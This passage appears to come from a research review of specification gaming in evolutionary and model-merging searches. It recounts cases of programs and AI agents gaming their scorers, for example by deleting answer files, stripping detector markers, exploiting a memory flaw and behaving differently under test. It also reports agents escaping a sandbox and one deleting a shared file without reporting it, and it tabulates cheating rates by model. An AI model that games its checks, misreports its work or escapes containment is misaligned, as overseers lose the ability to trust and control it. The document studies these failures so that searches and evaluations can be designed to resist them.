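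Krcah then changed the measure to the height reached by the block that started closest to the ground, so a tower that stood still would score almost nothing. Some of the new creatures were extremely tall, and their scores were nearly ten times better. When Krcah watched them move, he saw that they weren't jumping. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up into the air as the body turned over.

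The second measure blocked the exploit that Krcah had seen but allowed another. The numbers alone looked like a breakthrough, and the exploit became clear only when the creatures were watched. Lehman and colleagues do not report a third measure that worked, but they describe a fix for a similar case. Karl Sims had scored creatures on their average speed over the ground and got tall ones that fell over. He fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

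### Programs that passed the tests and stayed broken

GenProg is an evolutionary system that repairs faulty computer programs. Its fitness function is the number of tests a modified program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

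In another experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs received perfect scores at once. The researchers inspected these programs by hand and found that they were still broken. One program had deleted the text files when it ran, and without them the scoring code gave full marks to every program.

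A third project limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, since a sleeping program uses none. In each case the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour, and eventually got programs that worked.

### Networks that used the order of the food

Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune studied how neural networks learn new things without losing old ones. They evolved networks that controlled simulated agents. They presented each agent with a series of objects and rewarded or punished it for eating them. In each generation they randomly changed which objects were poisonous, so that each agent would have to learn this during its lifetime instead of inheriting it.

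Some networks scored well even though they had almost no connections, ignored most of what their sensors detected, and could not tell a mushroom from an apple. The team found that its test always alternated food and poison, so a network could get every answer right by doing the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. Putting the objects in random order solved the problem.

### Organisms that stopped replicating under test

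Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves and compete for computing time. An organism that performs certain tasks runs its code faster, so it replicates faster. Ofria wanted to study robustness to harmful mutations, so he tried to stop replication from speeding up. After each mutation, his system paused, moved the mutant to an isolated test environment and measured how fast it replicated there. The system removed any mutant that replicated faster than its parent.

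Replication rates held steady at first and then began to rise again. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs, so they looked harmless in the test and replicated quickly everywhere else.

He then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms could no longer distinguish the test from the normal environment, so the successful ones performed the speed-up tasks only some of the time. Organisms that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and those that passed went on to replicate faster.

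Ofria eventually fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. The isolated test had sampled behaviour in a different place from where selection acted. Tracking lineages removed this mismatch because Ofria was now measuring the same replication speed that gave an organism its advantage.

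The arithmetic behind the partial failure applies to any test of a system that behaves randomly. If a behaviour appears with probability p on each trial, the probability that k independent trials all miss it is (1 − p)ᵏ. When p = 0.5, one trial misses the behaviour half the time, and five trials miss it about 3% of the time. But if a fault appears in 1% of a language model's replies, a test of 100 prompts misses it about 37% of the time.

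### How much the anecdotes prove

Lehman and colleagues call their selection a "greatest hits" collection. They chose surprising stories from those that researchers thought worth sending in, and nobody counted the runs in which the fitness function worked as intended. The collection therefore gives no base rate, and someone planning a merge search cannot use it to estimate whether exploits occur in one run out of two or one out of a thousand. They judge that the most common kind of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select and what they did select, but this does not show how often such gaps occur across all runs.

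The collection is also biased in the other direction, because it includes only exploits that researchers noticed and leaves out those that looked like ordinary success. These researchers had unusually good chances to notice exploits, since they could watch a creature fall over or read a short program.

The anecdotes show that a candidate does not need to be intelligent to score highly in an unintended way. GenProg's programs had no model of the scoring code. Random variation produced a program that deleted some files, and selection kept it because its score was high.

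### Searches in which a language model writes the candidates

In newer systems, a language model proposes the changes. AlphaEvolve, from Google DeepMind, keeps a population of programs, has a language model rewrite some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator that the user usually supplies. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution in most of them and improved on it in several.

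They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the set-up. One source was a scorer that checked a condition only at separate points when it should have held everywhere. For example, if a function must never be negative but the scorer checks it only at whole numbers, −sin²(πx) passes because it is zero at every whole number, even though it is negative everywhere in between. Another source was unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the set-up. Terence Tao, one of the four mathematicians, writes in a blog post (reproduced on neonvagabond.xyz as *math discovery at scale*) that AlphaEvolve was extremely good at finding exploits in the verification code. For instance, it used degenerate solutions or took advantage of scoring that was too forgiving of approximate ones. Neither account gives the frequency of these exploits.

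Forgiving scores are hard to avoid because a search needs partial credit, and a strict pass-or-fail test gives it too little guidance. But a generous score also gives credit for the wrong things. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which also used AlphaEvolve, reports that without a smooth, carefully shaped score, the search tends to stagnate or exploit loopholes in the evaluator.

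Georgiev and colleagues responded by building safeguards into the scorers. In a problem about points in a plane, they gave a score of minus infinity whenever two points were too close together or three formed too thin a triangle, which kept rounding errors from passing as solutions. In a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest object that fits around a corner, they moved the shape in very small steps and rigorously checked which points stayed inside the corridor. They estimate the resulting volume at 1.84 but claim only 1.81, the volume they could guarantee.

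One of their problems shows that the score can override the instructions. It came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The prompt asked for a construction that works for every n, but the team scored the programs only on perfect squares such as 2025. AlphaEvolve found the optimal tiling for every perfect square, but programs that did this performed inconsistently on other values of n. The scorer worked correctly, but because it tested only perfect squares, the search did not favor programs that also worked for other sizes.

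*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools for reading and editing software. Each agent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a change to its own code and implements it. The model's weights stay fixed. The system picks parents roughly in proportion to their scores, favouring those with few offspring. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, rose from 20% to 50%.

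In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the agents from reporting tool use that had never happened, such as claiming to have run tests. The score depended on a detector that looked for special markers in the agent's logs. One agent removed the markers, so the detector found nothing and the agent got a perfect score. The team caught this by inspecting the changes to the agent's code.

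Sakana AI had a more public failure in February 2025 with its AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics chips. The system scored code on its speed, provided the output was correct. Some of the code exploited a memory-handling flaw in the evaluation program, which let it bypass the correctness check. Outside users noticed when they ran the published code and did not get the advertised speed. Sakana AI acknowledged the problem and revised its evaluation and its claims.

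An exploit can also spread by example when a language model sees earlier candidates. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents shared a record of one another's submissions. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid did not study evolutionary search, but AlphaEvolve also shows its language model earlier programs. Such a search probably needs to delete failed exploits from the record, not just give them low scores.

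In most merge searches, candidates have no access to each other's answers, so an exploit cannot spread through them. CMA-ES carries only the numbers in the merge recipes from one generation to the next. An exploit can therefore spread only by inheritance, when recipes similar to a high-scoring one produce models that use the same exploit.

### Which exploits carry over to merges

A merge recipe sets weights and contains no code, and a merged model that answers a fixed list of questions produces only text, so neither can delete the answer key or change the scoring program. That rules out the file deletion seen with GenProg, the removal of markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine and the use of a memory flaw in the AI CUDA Engineer.

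Exploits that need only a loose measure do carry over to model merging. The empty list passed because the test accepted a trivial output, and a benchmark that extracts one number from a long answer can likewise accept nonsense. The exploit based on alternating food and poison carries over in a modified form. A merge usually answers each question separately, so it cannot use their order, but if option C is correct in 40% of four-option questions, a merge that favours C scores above chance even if it cannot answer any of them. Shuffling the options removes this advantage, much as shuffling the objects did. Reward hacking against a model that grades the answers also carries over, and resembles the unreliable queries in the AlphaEvolve experiments.

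Ofria's case applies to model merging only if the search creates two opposing selection pressures. In his experiment, the test removed fast replicators while the normal environment rewarded them. In an ordinary merge search, the test is the only source of selection, so a merge gains nothing by behaving differently elsewhere. But if a search rejects candidates that comply with a list of hostile prompts and then rewards compliance on everything else, it could favour merges that refuse the listed prompts and comply with similar ones. Guo and colleagues' EvoPref changes its prompts every generation, which is similar to the random inputs that only partly solved Ofria's problem. Scoring refusal and helpfulness on the same answers would come closer to the fix that worked. This reasoning is based on the structure of the two searches, not on any merge experiment.

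Fixed questions no longer provide protection when the scorer runs what the merge writes. A merge tested on programming problems is in roughly the same position as GenProg's candidates, and its code can affect any file that the test environment lets it access. A merge that acts as an agent, issuing commands and seeing the results, can do more. CycleQD, a Sakana AI method, already scores merges on operating-system and database tasks.

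Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped an offline test environment and attacked the model repository Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. Those agents ran on frontier models, whereas the merges in published searches are mostly far smaller. A small merge is unlikely to plan anything like this, but GenProg's example suggests that a search that tries thousands of candidates may find ways to exploit its scorer even if none of the candidates can plan.

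### Selecting parents by agent scores

Unlike the anecdotes, tests of agents measure how often cheating occurs. The security company Gray Swan publishes one such measure in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal describes 11 environments and five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

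The table combines figures from Gray Swan and Faisal.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are uncertain enough that neighbouring rows may not really differ. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is much too large to be chance. The open-weight models matter most here, because people can merge only models whose weights they have. All four of them cheated in at least a sixth of runs.

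Cheating can affect a merge search because it can raise scores a great deal. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 frontier models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited 1,518 runs individually. When they were not told to avoid cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by, for example, searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's files. A model that never cheated and passed 40% of the tasks would have ranked below the average model, despite solving more tasks without cheating.

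Other evaluators have found the same behaviour on other tests. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. The US standards agency NIST reviewed transcripts from several benchmarks and had people confirm each case of successful cheating. Its examples include agents using information they were not meant to have on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark the Darwin Gödel Machine uses to select parents.

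These findings suggest that a merge search scored on agent tasks could favour parents that cheat. If two parents have similar skills but one also takes shortcuts that the scorer doesn't detect, recipes that give the cheating parent more weight will score higher. The search would then increase that parent's share, even though nobody asked for cheating. This is an inference from separate results, none of which involved merging, and it holds only if merged models inherit the tendency to cheat. Ilharco and colleagues' work with toxic text makes that plausible, but cheating as an agent takes many steps and might not survive merging.

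There are two further reasons for caution. Gray Swan compared models from different developers, whereas the parents in a merge search usually share a base model, so their cheating rates may be much closer together. Cheating also isn't simply related to ability, since the seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models are among the strongest. A search might therefore find parents that score well without cheating, if the pool contains any.

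Telling the merges not to cheat would help only partly. When Kouremetis added the harshest prompt against cheating, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under the prompts. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test's own infrastructure, just as blocking one exploit made others more prominent in Krcah's creatures.

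*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) counts cheating without relying on people or an AI judge to spot it. It plants detectable shortcuts in command-line and coding tasks, so software can identify a run that uses one. A merge search that rejected such runs would be selecting against the planted shortcuts in particular, and might keep merges that use others. It would be safer to leave the planted shortcuts out of the fitness function and use them to compare the winning merge with its parents. Merging an honest and a cheating model with the same base at several mixing weights, then running this comparison, would directly test whether merges inherit cheating.

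## Deceptive fitness landscapes

A fitness function can rank every finished candidate correctly and still lead a search away from the best one. This happens when the changes needed to reach the best candidate lower the score at first, while other changes raise it and lead to a dead end. Researchers in evolutionary computation call such a problem deceptive. The term describes how scores guide the search, not whether a model deceives its overseers.

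A fitness landscape represents a search as terrain, where each recipe for combining models is a location and its score is the height there. A local optimum is a hilltop from which every small step leads down, even though there is a higher hill elsewhere. Many landscapes with local optima are still easy to search. If the ground rises overall towards the highest peak, a search that sometimes takes long steps or starts from several places will usually get there. In a deceptive landscape, the overall slope leads away from the highest peak.

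Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe a deceptive objective as one "actively pointing the wrong way". They compare it to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers apart and loosens only when you push them together. In their experiments, they call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't reach the goal in a reasonable time. Under Goldberg's narrower original definition (1987), a problem is deceptive if the parts that look best on their own do not combine into the best whole. Cao and colleagues' pruning experiment resembled this kind of deception, since removing every layer that had seemed harmful on its own made the merge worse.

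### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley's answer was novelty search, which ignores the objective while it searches. The user first decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, this might be the place where it stops. The algorithm then gives each candidate a score called sparseness:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the candidate's behaviour, μ₁ to μₖ are the k most similar behaviours found so far, and dist measures how much two behaviours differ. If k is 3 and the nearest behaviours are 2, 3 and 7 units away, the sparseness is 4. Candidates with high sparseness become parents. Those above a threshold also enter a permanent archive, so a candidate that repeats an old behaviour receives a low score. The software uses the goal only to decide when to stop, by checking whether a candidate has solved the task.

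Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot with distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. An algorithm called NEAT evolved the small neural network that steered it. One version scored robots on how close to the goal they finished, one scored them on novelty, and one gave them random scores. The mazes had dead ends near the goal, so under the first version a robot stuck behind the last wall outscored one that had started the correct detour.

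They also evolved controllers for a two-legged robot, with distance travelled in 15 seconds as the objective. Early on, lunging forward and falling scores well. Swinging the legs is a start toward walking, but it scores nothing if the robot falls over.

| Test | Fitness | Novelty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium maze, average evaluations | 56,334 | 18,274 | not given |
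| Hard maze, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard maze without outer walls, runs solved | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not tested |
| Walking, average distance | 2.88 m | 4.04 m | not tested |
| Walking, best distance | 6.8 m | 13.7 m | not tested |

On the hard maze, rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better than rewarding robots at random. Novelty search needed an average of 35,109 evaluations in its successful runs. In the walking task, 80% of novelty search runs produced a repeating stride, while more than 40% of fitness-based runs settled on gaits of fewer than four steps.

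Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022), fitness-based search solved the medium maze in all 50 runs but never solved two harder ones. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), the best fitness found by fitness-based search on the hard maze rose to around 260 almost immediately and then stopped improving. Someone watching the fitness curve could easily conclude that the search had found the best solution available, because the curve would also flatten if it had.

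These results show that changing only the reward can turn near-certain failure into near-certain success. They don't show how common deception is, because Lehman and Stanley designed the mazes to be deceptive.

### Fixed habits that beat learning

In a T-maze, an agent walks up a corridor and turns left or right, and one side holds a larger reward. The larger reward sometimes changes sides, so the best agent remembers which side had it and switches when that side no longer does.

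Suppose the larger reward switches sides once, after 80 of 100 trials. An agent that always turns towards the first good side collects it 80 times, and an agent that learns perfectly collects it about 98 times. But an agent that has only partly evolved the ability to learn, which varies its turns but can't yet remember the result, collects it only about 50 times. The fitness function correctly ranks the perfect learner first, but selection discards the partial learner in favour of the agent that always turns the same way.

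Risi, Hughes and Stanley (2010), in *Evolving Plastic Neural Networks With Novelty Search*, found this trap in several learning tasks. Fitness at first rises more easily without learning, so evolution tends to settle on a fixed rule. Novelty search found intermediate behaviours that fitness-based search missed. The earlier *How Novelty Search Escapes The Deceptive Trap Of Learning To Learn* (Risi, Vanderbleek and colleagues, 2009) used a T-maze with adjustable deceptiveness, and novelty search again did significantly better. *Overcoming Deception in Evolution of Cognitive Behaviors* extends the result to T-maze tasks that require agents to communicate or remember.

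A merge search could fall into a similar trap. A small change in one mixing weight might make a merge format its answers better, or favour the answer option that is most often correct. Better reasoning might require several weights to change together. If the search finds the shortcut first, later batches will cluster around it, even if a better reasoner would have scored higher. These studies did not test merges, so this is an inference from how selection works.

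### Re-evolving the Picbreeder images

Picbreeder is a website where visitors evolve pictures by choosing the ones they like from a set of 15. Visitors can also continue evolving pictures that others have published. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, took six pictures that people had evolved this way and made each one a target for the same algorithm. The fitness function measured how closely a candidate resembled the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times per target, with 150 candidates per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run.

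| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

The Skull's ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. People kept them because they were appealing, whereas selecting for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated them. Woolley and Stanley argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would have worked even worse, because it would have penalised those ancestors more heavily. Even the runs that succeeded in reproducing the Crescent produced larger networks, with 26 connections on average compared with 7 in the original.

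The comparison is uneven, though. Picbreeder's visitors were not trying to make a skull, and any attractive picture would have counted as a success. A search that targets the Skull afterwards has to reproduce one particular picture, which is harder. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the algorithm found the Skull only once, and reply that its value lies in regularly producing interesting pictures. That is a fair point about creativity, but someone who orders a merge usually wants a particular ability. The experiment shows that resemblance to a goal can be a poor guide to the steps that lead there, but not that an undirected search would find what somebody asked for.

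*Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (Woolley and Stanley, 2013) added human judgement to the maze experiment. Six users familiar with evolutionary algorithms looked at robots' paths and picked promising ones. They could have the software breed from their choices, look for novel variations or optimise for the goal. They solved the hard maze in 7,481 evaluations on average, compared with 33,320 for novelty search alone, and made about 32 choices per run.

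The users could see the map, which gave them an advantage. To check how much this mattered, Woolley and Stanley also wrote a fitness function that rewarded robots for passing waypoints along the correct route. This removed the deception, and the search solved the maze in 26,954 evaluations, while search with ordinary fitness solved it in only 4 of 30 runs. A better objective can fix the problem when somebody knows the route, but the users still contributed something that the waypoints did not.

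Unlike an automatic search that selects only on score, a person merging models by hand can keep a promising merge that scores poorly. But a few dozen human choices may achieve less in merging than in guiding a robot, because a person can see a robot's whole path on one screen but must read many answers to judge a merge.

### A language adapter and a mathematics adapter

A merge search could get stuck when adding a mathematics adapter trained in English to a Japanese adapter held at a fixed weight. In this example, as in Akiba and colleagues' search, an answer scores only if it is both correct and in Japanese. The numbers are invented, on the assumption that the language of an answer doesn't depend on whether it is correct.

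| Weight of mathematics adapter | Correct in any language | In Japanese | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 30% | 90% | 27 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 20 |
| 0.75 | 80% | 45% | 36 |
| 1 | 85% | 20% | 17 |

A hill-climbing search tries neighbouring recipes and moves only if the score rises. Starting from a weight of 0, it moves to 0.25 and stops, because the score at 0.5 is lower. It never reaches 0.75, where the score is 36.

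At every step, the merge gets better at mathematics and answers in Japanese less often. The valley appears because the merge starts switching to English before most of its improvement in mathematics, and an answer in the wrong language scores zero even if its mathematics is correct.

Testing every weight is easy for one adapter with five possible values, but eight such adapters give 390,625 combinations. CMA-ES is less likely to get stuck on a lower hill than a hill-climber, since its candidates can cover both sides of a valley. It is more likely to get stuck when the lower hill is broad and the higher one narrow, because most of the first batch then lands on the lower hill and the search narrows around it.

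### Measured landscapes of merged models

Few researchers have measured how a merged model's score varies with the mixing weights, and most of what they have found looks smooth. *SLIM* (Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo, 2026) has the most thorough measurements. It merged eight fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, and separately eight of Llama-3.1-8B, covering instructions, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. For each set, it tested every model alone and every equal pair, which took 36 evaluations, and fitted a quadratic surface to the average score. It then used that surface to predict the scores of 150 new mixtures of all eight models.

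A quadratic surface can have one peak or one dip along any straight line, so it cannot represent the two peaks in the adapter example. The predictions should have been poor if real landscapes had many valleys between peaks, but the predicted and measured rankings had a correlation of 0.936 for Gemma and 0.959 for Llama, where 1 is perfect agreement.

An average across skills can hide a poor result in one of them. For Gemma's mathematics score alone, the correlation was −0.24, so the surface had a weak tendency to rank better mixtures below worse ones. The mathematics landscape may be uneven, or the scores may have differed too little for their ranking to mean much.

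Narrower studies mostly agree. *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026) measures accuracy along the straight line between a model's released weights and its fine-tuned weights. Accuracy rose from 72.9% to 92.6% and never fell below its starting value, and the halfway model scored 6.9 points higher than linear interpolation would predict. *MergeMix* (2026) reports that math and code scores changed more smoothly with the mixing ratio for merged models than for models trained on the corresponding data mixtures. *Dynamic Fisher-weighted Model Merging via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) maps accuracy over two mixing weights for a pair of T5 models and finds a large region of good settings, though from a single run.

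*The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), which mixes models that answer directly with models that reason at length first, comes closer to the adapter example. As the reasoning model's weight increased, accuracy on reasoning tasks changed slowly at first and then more sharply. A nearly flat stretch gives a search little guidance, and an added penalty could turn it into a valley.

*Bridging Spherical Black-Box Optimizers* (Ackermann and Peluchetti, 2026) treats merging on a small evaluation budget as a problem with several optima and uses methods that can pursue more than one at a time. This is compatible with the results showing smooth landscapes, because chance errors in a small test can create peaks that would flatten if the test had more questions.

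None of these studies mapped scores under a rule that gives zero to answers in the wrong language. Akiba and colleagues searched under such a rule and found a merge far better than its parents, so any deception in that landscape was not severe enough to ruin the search. It is unknown whether an even better merge lay across a valley of low scores.

### When a search loosens its objective

An ordinary fitness function selects parents that do the task well, at least as measured by the score. Novelty search escapes deception by selecting parents for being different instead, which means it no longer selects for what the user asked for.

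The final test restores some of the connection. A maze robot either reaches the goal or doesn't, so it hardly matters why the algorithm kept its ancestors. But a merged model is usually tested on a benchmark, which leaves much of its behaviour unmeasured. A model that had lost part of its safety training in the merge might behave unusually enough for novelty search to favour it, then pass a final test that covers only mathematics. This case is hypothetical, but it shows why novelty search needs a final test broader than the original score.

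The behaviour measure also needs to be designed as carefully as a fitness function. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, novelty search solved it in only 5 of 100 runs, because robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside, and these counted as much as new places inside the maze. Keeping the objective did not help, since fitness-based search succeeded only twice.

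Milder approaches keep the objective and add some pressure for variety, as Abrantes and colleagues do when merging models. Lehman and Stanley themselves suggest using novelty search to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it, or letting candidates reproduce only if they meet a minimal criterion. The more of the original request a search includes in its objective or minimal criterion, the less it depends on the final test.

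### When a safety penalty hides a safe merge

Developers may include a penalty for unsafe answers in the score to keep the search from selecting unsafe merges. Suppose the score is accuracy minus two points for every percentage point of unsafe answers, and the search can add a mathematics adapter, a safety adapter or both.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Unsafe answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting merge | 50% | 2% | 46 |
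| With mathematics adapter | 60% | 10% | 40 |
| With safety adapter | 47% | 1% | 45 |
| With both | 62% | 1% | 60 |

A search that adds one adapter at a time rejects both the mathematics adapter and the safety adapter and keeps the starting merge. Without the penalty, it would add them in that order and reach a merge that is safer and more accurate than the starting one. But it might just as easily continue to a merge with 65% accuracy and 12% unsafe answers, so simply removing the penalty is a bad remedy.

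These numbers are also invented, and there is little evidence that real penalties do this. CMA-ES changes all the weights at once, so it could add both adapters in one step. In Jeong and colleagues' experiment, safety made up a fifth of the average score, and that average was still easy to predict. A harsh penalty, or a score of zero for any unsafe answer, would create steeper slopes than an average does, but their experiment included neither.

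A developer could check whether the safety penalty is keeping the search from finding better merges by running the search twice, once with the penalty and once with safety recorded separately, then applying the same strict safety limit to both sets of results. If the second search finds a better merge that meets the limit, the penalty probably kept the first search from finding it. The second search will also build more unsafe merges, and someone has to make sure nobody releases them.

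### Splitting the objective into parts

A search can also escape deception while still pursuing the user's objective. Boldi, Ding and Spector (2023), in *Objectives Are All You Need*, split one objective into as many as 64 smaller ones and choose parents by lexicase selection. To choose each parent, the algorithm shuffles the objectives. It keeps only the candidates that do best on the first, then only the best of those on the second, and continues until one candidate remains or the objectives run out. Any objective can come first, so a candidate that excels on one can become a parent even if its total score is poor.

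In the Japanese mathematics example, the two objectives are correctness in any language and the share of answers in Japanese. When correctness comes first, the algorithm chooses a weight of 0.5 over 0.25 because 40% of the answers are correct rather than 30%. It then moves to 0.75 and on to 1, crossing the valley. When the share of answers in Japanese comes first, it stays at a weight of 0. Once the search has reached 1, the best merge, at 0.75, does not have the highest score on either objective, so the software must also record every candidate's total score to avoid losing that merge.

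Likewise, in the safety example, the merge with only the mathematics adapter survives when accuracy comes first, and adding the safety adapter to it gives the best merge. Because unsafe candidates can become parents, the safety limit has to apply when the final merge is chosen.

Boldi and colleagues tested the method on a deceptive maze, dividing a robot's progress towards the goal into separate objectives according to where in the maze it occurred. Only the version with a single objective failed to find a way to the goal. The divided versions found the best solution faster than MAP-Elites, a method designed to preserve different behaviours. On the knight's tour, where a chess knight must visit every square exactly once, versions with 16 and 64 objectives also beat MAP-Elites. The separate objectives add up to the original one, so the method still pursues the original objective and needs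 no separate measure of diversity.

In the deceptive maze, splitting progress by time worked about as well as splitting it by place, so the way the user divides the objective seemed to matter little. The choice mattered more when the aim was to explore the whole maze. The experiments had ten runs per method and did not involve language models.

In a merge search, lexicase selection would naturally treat each test question as a separate part of the score, which exposes it to chance error. Suppose 100 candidates each have a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of one another. Each question removes about 30% of the remaining candidates, so about 13 questions decide which one becomes a parent, and with so few questions the choice is mostly luck. Grouping the questions by topic would make each choice more reliable but leave the search with fewer separate routes around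 a fitness valley.

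## Archive design and which models the search keeps

To cross a valley of low scores, a search has to keep some merges that are not currently the best. It stores them in an archive, the set of candidates from which it breeds new merges and usually takes its final result. The rules for adding merges to the archive and removing them matter most, because a merge outside the archive can't become a parent, however useful or safe it might be.

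### A small MAP-Elites grid

The best-known method of this kind is MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015. The user chooses a fitness function and one or more descriptors, which are measured properties such as the average length of an answer. The software divides each descriptor's range into intervals, forming a grid in which each cell holds at most one candidate.

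*Synergizing Quality-Diversity with Descriptor-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a search that starts with random candidates and then repeats a loop. The algorithm picks parents from the archive, giving every occupied cell the same chance, and alters or combines them to make new candidates. It measures each new candidate's fitness and descriptors, and uses the descriptors to assign the candidate to a cell. If the cell is empty, the algorithm stores the candidate there. Otherwise, the new candidate replaces the existing one only if its fitness is higher.

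In this invented example, a merge search has four cells. Fitness is the percentage of mathematics questions a model answers correctly, and the descriptors are the length and language of its answers.

| Merge | Correct | Length | Language | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | short | Japanese | fills an empty cell |
| B | 55% | long | English | fills an empty cell |
| C | 48% | long | Japanese | fills an empty cell |
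| D | 52% | long | English | rejected, because B scores higher |
| E | 46% | short | Japanese | replaces A |
| F | 12% | short | English | fills an empty cell |

The archive ends up with B, C, E and F. A search that kept the four highest-scoring merges would have kept D instead of F. F has by far the lowest score of the six, but the archive keeps it because no other merge gives short answers in English. F is also as likely as B to become a parent. If each new merge has two different parents, half of the next batch will descend from F.

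Suppose a seventh merge gives long answers in Japanese and gets 49% right, so it replaces C. If C refuses harmful requests and the new merge complies with them, the search has replaced a safe model with an unsafe one to gain one percentage point. The archive doesn't record this change because no descriptor measures refusals, and a grid preserves variety only in the properties that somebody chose to measure.

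### Descriptors that line up with quality

Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016), in *Quality Diversity*, studied how the choice of descriptor affects the search. They call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new values of it tends to lead to better performance. They tested simulated robots in three mazes. A robot's stopping place is an aligned descriptor, since a search that keeps finding new stopping places will eventually find the goal. For an unaligned descriptor, they recorded whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each fifth of its run. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, and robots can produce all of them without reaching the goal.

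The team compared 15 search methods, running each 20 times in each of three mazes, for 900 runs in total. In the two harder mazes, every method that used stopping place, alone or with facing direction, made more progress than an ordinary search on fitness, while every method that used only direction made less. In the hardest maze, only one direction-only method reached the goal, with two solutions in 20 runs.

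The team also measured how good and how varied the robots were across the 1,024 direction patterns. In the hardest maze, searches that used stopping place did better on this measure than searches that used direction, even though direction was the variety being measured. The direction searches did worse because they never got far enough into the maze to find good examples.

Every cell in an archive can be filled even when many of the solutions are poor, so counting filled cells can make a flawed search look perfect. On the easiest maze, a perfect collection would have scored 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs that used direction scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000, but three scored 791,000, 680,000 and 421,000. Those three runs filled every cell, but many of the cells held robots that had never left the dead end around the start.

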